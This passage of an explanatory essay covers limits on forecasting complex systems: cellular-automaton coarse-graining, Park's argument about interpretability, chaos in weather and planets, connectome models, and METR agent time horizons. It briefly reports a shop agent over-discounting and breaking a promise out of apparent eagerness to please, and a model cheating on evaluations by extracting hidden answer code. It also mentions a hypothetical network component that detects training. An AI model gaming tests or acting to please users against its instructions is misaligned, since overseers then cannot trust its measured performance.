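Some of the detail that this summary discards strongly affects the exact future. Changing one small pattern in the starting row of Rule 146 can produce differences that keep spreading for as long as the automaton runs, but these differences never change the coarse description. A coarse forecast can therefore be reliable even when an exact forecast of the same system is extremely sensitive to small details.

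Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and equivalents. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether these rules could not be coarse-grained or whether their search had been too small. They could try every useful way of summarising a block of cells as a 0 or 1 only for blocks of up to four cells, because there are 65,534 such summaries for a block of four but more than four billion for a block of five.

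A coarse rule can be nearly as complicated as the original, so the figure of 240 doesn't mean that 240 rules are easy to predict. One coarse version of Rule 110 merges just two of the 64 patterns that a block of six cells can hold. Another makes a coarse cell 1 if its block of five reads 01010, and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after the starting row every coarse cell is 0 forever. This forecast about an irreducible system is correct but not very interesting. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that had been proven irreducible, so this is also the only case in which Israeli and Goldenfeld could go from a rule with such a proof to a predictable one. Here they use "irreducible" to mean that some questions about the automaton's unlimited future are undecidable, which is easier to prove than Wolfram's claim about work.

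Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example by looking beyond the 256. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, examines a universal automaton by Albert and Culik whose cells have 14 possible values. Albert and Culik left part of the rule table open. If the gaps are filled by letting cells keep their values, the automaton has a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. This coarse version shows the permanent locations of three kinds of structure, even though the automaton can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every automaton has some coarse version if the blocks are large enough. They support this with numerical experiments but don't have a proof, and many of the coarse versions they count are as trivial as the one for 01010.

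For each automaton, though, only certain summaries pass the test, and the one a forecaster cares about may not be among them.

### Park's case for running the agent

Peter Park applied irreducibility to AI agents in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). Interpretability is research into how neural networks work inside. Park assumes that large networks are more like living systems than like the simple objects of physics. Training, like evolution, produces intricate structure that nobody designed.

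He then turns to ecology, quoting Beckage and colleagues, who contrast ecosystems with the solar system. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's orientation millions of years ahead without working through the years between, but they argue that an ecologist has no model that can do this for a forest or a lake. It is hard to say in advance which features of a species' surroundings will matter to it, communities contain many interacting parts, and organisms can create conditions that didn't exist before. This makes it hard to predict what an invasive species will do, for example, although ecologists can often explain the damage afterwards.

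Park thinks the same three things are true of an advanced AI agent in the world, so the agent and its environment together are probably irreducible. If they are, a detailed forecast takes at least as much computation as running the agent in an exact copy of its environment, even for someone who studies its internals. If nobody knows the environment in advance, forecasters have to rely on simple models built from sound general principles. These can remain correct in unfamiliar conditions but predict much less. A model of voting, for example, might predict that turnout rises in a crisis but not by how much. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, but Park considers such precise success rare. He therefore prefers safety plans that rely on simple measures, such as limiting what an agent can do, and on testing agents in containment, much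 as virologists study dangerous viruses in high-security laboratories.

Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, as a warning. About a year after it began, close to a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan told the *Guardian* that the larger simulation was "radically premature". Park blames irreducibility for the project's failure and expects detailed interpretability of advanced AI to fail too, at least if researchers have little time.

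### The AlphaZero reply

In the comments on Park's post, someone named Erik agreed that nobody will be able to predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it, but he pointed out that people mostly want to know something coarser, such as whether it will kill them. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though no one can list the moves it will make without running it. If researchers examined the inside of an unfamiliar chess network and found that it searched through possible continuations and gave high scores to clearly winning positions, they could make an educated guess, before it had played a game, that it would play well.

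This is a good reply to the claim that internals are useless for forecasting. It works for AlphaZero because very different sequences of moves end in the same result, and because the program keeps choosing moves that lead there. But discovering that the program searches isn't enough for the forecast, because its scores also have to be accurate and its opponent has to be weaker. In practice, people are confident that AlphaZero will win mainly because they have seen it win. The same knowledge wouldn't help much with questions unrelated to winning, such as whether the program will move a particular pawn in the next game.

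The shop agent shows how the reply can fail outside chess. Predicting its losses from its internals would have required finding the eagerness to please that Anthropic later suspected, and working out when it would outweigh the instruction to make money. Erik argued that irreducibility doesn't rule out such a prediction, but he didn't claim it would be easy. He described a case in which researchers find the part of a network that checks whether it is still in training, and he called this story unrealistically optimistic.

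Other commenters pressed Park on the same point. Beth observed that people predict one another quite well from goals, habits and knowledge, so irreducibility can't mean that no simple model is useful. Park agreed, but said his main point was that it is difficult to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain, and that the assumptions researchers use to do so may not hold in a new environment.

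That reply makes the argument depend on a different premise, namely that researchers can't extract reliable coarse facts from a network's internals, or at least none that remain reliable in new surroundings. This may well be true, but it depends on how good interpretability is and how quickly it will improve. Irreducibility doesn't support that premise, since Albert and Culik's automaton is universal and still has a coarse version that anyone can predict. One commenter added that a model's forecasts can be likely to hold in new conditions without being guaranteed to, as in most sciences, and that nobody yet knows whether interpretability will turn out more like ecology, where forecasts transfer badly, or chemistry, where they often transfer well.

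The evidence from ecology and the Human Brain Project is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Ecologists who don't know which features of a habitat matter don't know the rule or the starting state, whereas irreducibility is the difficulty that remains once both are known. The neuroscientists who tried to simulate a brain didn't have its complete wiring or the rules by which its connections change. As a commenter called Beren pointed out, AI researchers do have the equivalent for their networks, along with exact measurements and repeatable experiments. The brain project's failure therefore can't show whether prediction would still fail when researchers have all of that.

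Running the agent to predict its behaviour also has problems. Park's claim assumes an exact copy of the environment, which nobody can make when the environment includes next month's customers. Even in a perfect copy, a single run would show only one of many ways the month could go, because a language model's output is partly random. Beren objected that running a dangerous system to find out whether it is dangerous is risky, which is a good reason to learn what one can from the weights first.

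### Is any trained agent irreducible?

It is easy to give an AI agent a task whose outcome nobody could expect to predict without working through the steps. A customer could ask the shop agent to write a program that runs Rule 110 for a million steps from some intricate starting row, then order oranges if a certain cell ends as 1 and lemons if it ends as 0. If the agent complies, predicting its order is exactly as hard as predicting that cell. This doesn't show that an ordinary month of orders is equally hard to predict, and nobody appears to have proved anything like that for a trained agent. Even about people, Wolfram says in his book only that he suspects trains of thought are often irreducible.

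Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable from outside. The agents in this proof are abstract machines with internal states, inputs and actions. The theorem assumes that they can achieve arbitrary goals, which is a lot to assume about a real agent. One such goal is to imitate a universal computer, so the agents turn out to be universal computers. The formal definition of irreducibility is also mistaken. It requires the shortest program that turns a process's input into its output to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process itself is such a program, and its length is fixed however long it runs. Rule 110 needs only its eight-entry table and a few instructions for applying it, whether it runs for ten steps or ten billion. Under this definition, no fixed program whose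 running time keeps growing can count as irreducible, including Rule 110.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's test is more useful for forecasting the shop's profits than a verdict on whether the agent is irreducible. The bank balance alone fails the test, because two shops with $1,000 each will have different balances next week if one is full of tungsten cubes priced below cost. Adding the stock and prices to the summary helps, but two shops that match on all three can still diverge if one agent's notes contain a promise to stop giving discounts. The agent in Project Vend didn't keep such a promise, so a forecaster would also need to know how much the agent's promises affect what it does. The forecaster could try to learn this by watching many conversations or by studying how the network uses its notes, and irreducibility is no reason to expect either method to fail.

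## What do weather, planets and brains show about predicting from the parts?

Someone who has an exact rule and a fast enough computer can still make a bad forecast if the starting state is slightly wrong. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by roughly the same factor in each unit of time. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, where e is about 2.718 and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction time:

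T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurements extend the forecast only logarithmically. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller always adds about 6.9/λ to how far ahead one can predict, however good the measurements already were.

A standard example is the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321. If we write x as sin²θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it, so the error growth rate λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. An error of 10^-6 in x takes about ln(100,000)/ln 2 ≈ 17 steps to reach 0.1. Individual runs vary a little, and two that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 first differ by more than 0.1 at step 18. Reducing the starting error to 10^-9 would add only ten steps.

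The doubling also gives a shortcut, since the value after n steps is sin²(2^n θ). The logistic map is therefore not irreducible in the sense of the last section. But the shortcut multiplies any error in θ by 2^n too, so it doesn't help someone who has measured the starting value imperfectly.

The same calculation shows how often x is small over a long run. Every angle above 90 degrees has the same x as some angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so we can use the smaller angle instead. For almost every starting value, repeated doubling then spreads the angles evenly over that range. x is below 0.1 when the angle is below arcsin(√0.1), or about 18.4 degrees, so x spends about 18.4/90 of the time below 0.1. The exact share is (2/π) arcsin(√0.1), with the arcsine in radians, which is about 20.5%. A forecaster who can't predict x at step 40 can still predict that about 205,000 of the first million values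 will be below 0.1.

A small change in the rule can also make a forecast of long-run frequency wrong. If the 4 in the rule becomes 3.83, a change of about 4%, almost every run settles into a cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Exact values are then easy to forecast, but x is never below 0.1 once it has settled, so the old figure of 20.5% is badly wrong.

### Weather, climate and planets

A forecast of rain next Tuesday predicts one specific course of the weather. Such forecasts are useful up to roughly ten days ahead, and meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces this limit to Charney and colleagues, though it is often credited to Edward Lorenz, who described how tiny errors grow into large ones and called this the butterfly effect.

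There may be a limit to how far ahead better instruments would let forecasters predict the weather, although the formula for T gives no such limit if λ is constant. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so λ rises as the remaining error shrinks to smaller scales. In an invented example, if the first halving of the error added two days to the forecast, the next added one day, the next half a day, and so on, better measurements could never add more than four days in total.

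The two-week limit may not be final, though. *Atmospheric Predictability* reports that researchers used a machine-learning weather model to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past dates, and found conditions from which the forecasts stayed skilful for at least 33 days. Because the dates were in the past, the researchers could choose starting conditions by checking them against the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't do. The same conditions helped less in a second model, so some of the adjustments had probably compensated for the first model's own errors.

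Climate forecasts are about long-run frequencies. Nobody can predict the temperature in London on a particular July day thirty years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Old temperature records are enough to show this, without any physics. They are much less useful for predicting averages after a large rise in greenhouse gases, because the rise changes the rule, as replacing 4 with 3.83 did. Climate scientists therefore simulate the new conditions with models based on physical equations.

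The solar system shows how much a known rule can add when there are no records to count. The idealised planet in the last section orbited alone, so a formula gave its position, but real planets pull on one another. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the inner solar system is chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million.

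In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years of the solar system 2,501 times, shifting Mercury's starting orbit by less than a millimetre each time. In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became stretched enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun. Astronomers can't observe thousands of copies of the solar system over billions of years, so they could only get this estimate by knowing the laws of motion and simulating them many times.

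### Forecasting weather without the equations

Some recent weather models are neural networks that learn the rule for each step from decades of past weather data. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts the state some hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so it still reaches day ten by working through the days before it. The best of these models match or beat traditional ones on many standard measures of accuracy and need far less computing once trained.

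Neural-network weather forecasts are good evidence that people can forecast a complicated system without an explanation of each step. Local functional knowledge is enough here, at least when there is a lot of data and the coming weather resembles past weather. But a network trained on ERA5, a common dataset, still learns partly from the physics equations it replaces, because ERA5 uses an equation-based weather model to fill in the places and times that nobody measured.

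An accurate learned model can also respond wrongly to small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) describes earlier tests that made tiny changes to the inputs of several such models, including Microsoft's Aurora. The forecasts didn't spread apart as quickly as the butterfly effect requires. The paper then examines four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, and concludes that future models need better physical constraints.

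This matters because forecasters often estimate the chance of a storm by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. If the runs stay too close together, the forecasters will be too confident. The same flaw could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, which is another reason to be cautious about the 33-day hindcasts. These models had learned from weather records what usually happens next, but they had not reliably learned how a slightly different start would have changed the outcome.

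### A chip with every wire mapped

Meteorologists know the atmosphere's equations much better than its exact state, but people can know both for a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore used a chip, the MOS 6502, to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. The 6502 ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the silicon, traced the connections between all 3,510 transistors and built a simulation from them. Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor as the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

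Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether methods from neuroscience would lead someone to the same explanation.

They first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. These do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one of the games happened to need at that point, but a researcher might have mistaken one for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

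Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for finding which parts of the chip influence which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and correctly found the chip's clock signal, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

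Jonas and Kording could predict everything the chip did in these games because they could simulate it perfectly. But their analysis didn't let them predict much about a fourth game without running it. For instance, they expected the results from disabling transistors to transfer badly to other games. An engineer who knows the chip's instructions could read the new game's program and work out what happens when the player runs out of lives.

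The experiment is limited evidence against analysing activity, because Jonas and Kording used the methods in a fairly naive way and recorded only the start-up of three games, with nobody playing. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

### From a fly's wiring to its behaviour

Neuroscientists have much less information to predict from. A connectome maps an animal's neurons and the synapses that connect them, which researchers usually trace from electron-microscope images. It doesn't record how each neuron responds to its inputs. The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation built from one "a twin of the wiring", because researchers have to assume how the neurons behave.

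*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain, based on very simple assumptions. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. More synapses make a signal stronger, and the predicted chemical transmitter determines whether the signal makes firing more or less likely. The researchers took almost all the numbers from earlier work and chose only one themselves, the strength per synapse. They set it so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would strongly drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube.

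The team then activated neurons in the model, simulated one second of activity thirty times, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. In one test they used light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, but someone who answered "no" every time would have been right for 92. Across all 164 testable predictions, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% when these 106 are excluded.

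Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments showed that they do. The model's results also depended on the actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, but with the correct strengths they activated it in every simulation.

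Several of the errors came from what the connectome leaves out. Simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect if the neurons it inhibits are already silent. The model also ignores slower chemical signals, which seem to matter for Usnea, a neuron it got wrong. The model succeeded at predicting which neurons respond within a second, which is very different from predicting what a fly will do over an afternoon.

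Researchers can fill in some of what a connectome leaves out by recording a few neurons. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) tested this with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. The other, the "student", had the same wiring but not the same individual neuron properties, and the researchers adjusted it until it reproduced the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

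The student could predict the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance from recordings of only a few others. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many separate numbers describe the pattern across the whole network, rather than on the number of neurons. For example, a circuit whose main pattern follows the fly's heading might need few recordings even if it were very large. The method failed without the wiring. The result is encouraging for describing a big network with a few measurements, although predicting unrecorded neurons isn't the same as predicting behaviour.

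Knowing what a circuit is for can also fill gaps in what is known about its parts. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system. Researchers adjusted the model's unknown values until it could detect motion. It then correctly predicted many of the ways individual neurons respond to moving images.

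### Putting the fly in a loop

A fly's movements change what it senses next, so predicting its behaviour requires modelling its body and surroundings as well as its brain. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 cells from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using parameter values published by Shiu and colleagues. They connected this network to a simulated body and surroundings. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and a second turned the network's output into walking.

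Twenty simulated flies, with different random inputs and starting conditions, explored nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. The researchers compared the real wiring with two altered versions and with a random walk at the fly's usual speed.

| Version | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Wiring shuffled, with each neuron keeping the same number of connections | 5.80 |
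| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk | 2.20 |

Minnick and colleagues also recorded the commands sent to the legs in each run. They then turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed those commands, ignoring the network's output. The fly reached only 2% of an arena's odour sources on average. When it could use its senses from the same rotated start, it reached 94%. So after a modest change in starting direction, the exact sequence of movements was almost useless as a forecast, but the prediction that the fly would find the odours was still very accurate. Errors grow in a chaotic system, but here the fly's senses let it correct them.

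The fly's success at finding odours also depended on very little of its brain's activity. The walking rule turns the body according to the difference in smell between left and right, multiplied by a number that summarises whether the mushroom body's output favours approach or avoidance. In an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When the researchers fixed that number by hand at about its usual value, all 20 flies reached all three. We can therefore forecast whether this fly will find an odour using one number in place of a region of 4,608 neurons. But this also means that the researchers' rule, not the connectome, steered the fly.

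The original model predicted well where an untrained fly would go, but it was less reliable about how experience would change the fly's behaviour. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body when an odour came with a simulated punishment. After training, none of the 20 simulated flies reached the odour, though all had before. Real flies learn to avoid smells in the same way. But the simulated flies learned to avoid the odour even when the punishment came without it, because about two-thirds of the relevant neurons kept firing with no smell present. To fix this, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one group of synapses to 15% of its original value.

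A simulation can also look realistic for reasons that have little to do with the wiring. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on a nematode worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained another network to translate the worm network's activity into movements, and the body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The study appeared two weeks after Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). A convincing walk is weak evidence that the wiring is responsible. Minnick and colleagues have better evidence, because they didn't train their connecting rules and the shuffled wiring did much worse under the same rules.

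### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An AI agent's network is more like the chip than the fly, since its developers can read all of it. They can also repeat a run exactly if they save the inputs and random draws and make the software do its arithmetic in the same order. Fly models that fail because of missing biology are therefore weak evidence about whether people can forecast an agent. Jonas and Kording's results are a more serious warning, because they had complete data and still learned little from standard methods. But AI researchers can design inputs that isolate one operation, which Jonas and Kording wished they could do with the chip.

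The formula for T is hard to apply to agents. A tiny numerical difference inside a language model usually doesn't change which token it chooses. If all the tokens stay the same, the next step starts from exactly the same text and the difference disappears. Occasionally, though, the difference changes a "yes" to a "no", and the run immediately takes a different course. Errors like these don't grow at a steady rate, so there may be no useful λ to measure.

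The larger difference is that Laskar had equations for the other planets as well as for the Earth, but nobody has any for the shop agent's customers. A forecaster could assume that they will keep asking for discounts at the same rate, as one might with July temperatures, but customers, unlike the weather, can change what they do once they learn how the agent behaves. If they discover that it gives way when they ask twice, more of them will ask twice, and last month's rate of discounts will be a poor guide to next month's.

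## How far does a success rate per step carry?

The simplest way to forecast a long run is to measure how often the agent gets a single step right and multiply. Suppose that it succeeds at each step with probability p, that its errors are independent of one another, and that any error ruins the run. The chance of getting through two steps is then p × p, and the chance of getting through n steps is p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which half of all runs succeed:

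n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Half the runs will fail by step 69 when p, the success rate per step, is 0.99, and by step 693 when p is 0.999. This forecast requires very little knowledge of the agent, since a success rate is local functional knowledge reduced to one number, but it does require a precise value for that number. An engineer who knows only that p is between 0.997 and 0.999 can forecast only that half the runs will fail by some step between 231 and 693.

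### Half-lives

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

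*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that the compounding formula explains these curves if one counts minutes of human work instead of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given that the run has not failed yet. If it is a constant h per minute, the agent completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−ht), and its 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success.

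The half-life also determines every other horizon. Success falls to 80% at a task length of −ln 0.8 / h and to 50% at −ln 0.5 / h, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, whatever h is. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of ten hours is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes or less.

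Ord thought that the good fit was indirect evidence about why agents fail. It is what one would expect if long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and if agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. But the prediction for 80% has become less accurate as agents have improved:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from it | 80% horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
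| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The first two rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the third uses its larger successor. The half-life model implies that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had already found them to be four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is nearly eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon.

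### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The gap could arise even if the hazard rate is constant within each task, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Overall, it would succeed on 80% of 21-minute tasks and 50% of 111-minute tasks. Extrapolating from the second figure at a constant hazard rate would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. The harder tasks cause nearly all the failures at short lengths, but by two hours the agent fails almost all of them, so extra length adds few failures. The pooled failure rate per minute therefore falls with length, even though it is constant within each task.

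METR's data contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had had a 50% chance on each task, six runs of the same task would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time. The forecast that the agent would succeed at half of two-hour tasks was therefore good for a large batch, but poor for most of the individual tasks in it.

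Ord had mentioned the effect of pooling in a footnote, but in February 2026 he concluded from newer curve fits that agents' hazard rates really do decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this. METR fits success rates with the formula 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where t is the task's length, T is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then 4^(−1/β) times T. If β is at most 1, which makes the 80% horizon at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates produces exactly the same curve. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview are both in that range.

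Running each task twice helps show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard rate h, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−ht) × e^(−ht) = e^(−2ht), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds at a task twice as long. This also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If hazard rates are constant, the 50% horizon for succeeding twice should therefore be half the ordinary one. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models in METR's data imply that it is shorter by a factor of only about 1.4 on the newer tasks and 1.3 on the older ones. This suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

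This result isn't strong evidence for a rising rate. It was clear for all five of the strongest models on the older tasks, but for none of the ten on the newer tasks when Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed. Runs that METR launched together might share causes of failure, and Zhao's check for this could easily have missed a modest effect. The difficulty of a task for an AI may also grow faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

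### The limits of METR's measurements

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. METR also doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Anyone who wants a 99% figure has to extrapolate, and the table shows that extrapolation can be very inaccurate even between 50% and 80%.

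Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour work that a machine can mark, and that OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show 80% horizons growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

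What counts as success can also be unclear. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Even a perfect time horizon wouldn't show how long the shop agent from earlier sections could be left alone. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Most of a month in the shop likewise consists of many small jobs, connected only by the stock, the prices and the agent's notes.

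### Recovery

The formula p^n assumes that a run never recovers from an error, but agents often notice a failed test or a rejected payment and try something else. The simplest way to allow for this is a chain with two states, "on task" and "off task". Suppose that an agent on task leaves it with chance 0.01 at each step, and that an agent off task returns with chance 0.04. If a share x of runs is on task now, the share at the next step is

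0.99x + 0.04(1 − x)

The share of runs on task, x, stops changing when as many runs leave as return, so 0.01x = 0.04(1 − x) and x = 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04) = 80%. If all the runs start on task, the share falls to within one percentage point of 80% after about 60 steps and stays there. If runs could never return, only 0.99^200, or 13%, would still be on task after 200 steps.

Halving the chance of return to 0.02 lowers the long-run share from 80% to 67%. An engineer who stopped each test at the first error would measure the same 1% error rate in all three cases and could not tell which one described the agent.

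The 80% is a predicted average. By step 200, 87% of the runs will have left the task at least once, so a shop owner who can't afford a single payment to a fraudster should still use p^n. If each step off task also carries a 0.005 chance of an irreversible error, about half of the runs will have failed permanently by step 770. Recovery makes the half-life about eleven times longer than 69 steps but doesn't eliminate it.

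An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake can change from one generation of models to the next. In the paper that introduced time horizons, METR examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 agent at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. So Ord may have been right to infer that the models he had data on recovered badly, but that inference may already be out of date.

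### Errors that lead to more errors

Independence is a separate assumption, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested it with a very easy task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

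In one test, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. If first-turn accuracy were 99%, the formula would predict that half the runs last 69 turns without an error. But even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half lasted 15 turns.

Testing the components separately would have been just as misleading. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but their accuracy declined once they also had to carry a total from one turn to the next.

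To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which shows that length alone does some harm. It fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Length harmed larger models less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

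Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models handle more additions in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

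Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial fix. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models did worse on a problem when their context contained a failed attempt at it. Frontier models were also affected, though less than small open ones. In a puzzle about making 24 from given numbers, the new solutions stayed noticeably close to the failed one, and labelling the attempt as wrong generally didn't prevent this. The result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because a failed attempt is relevant to retrying the same problem, so a model is more likely to draw on it.

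In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult science questions after seeing wrong answers, and more than three-quarters of their wrong choices repeated an error they had seen. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh, but a 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way.

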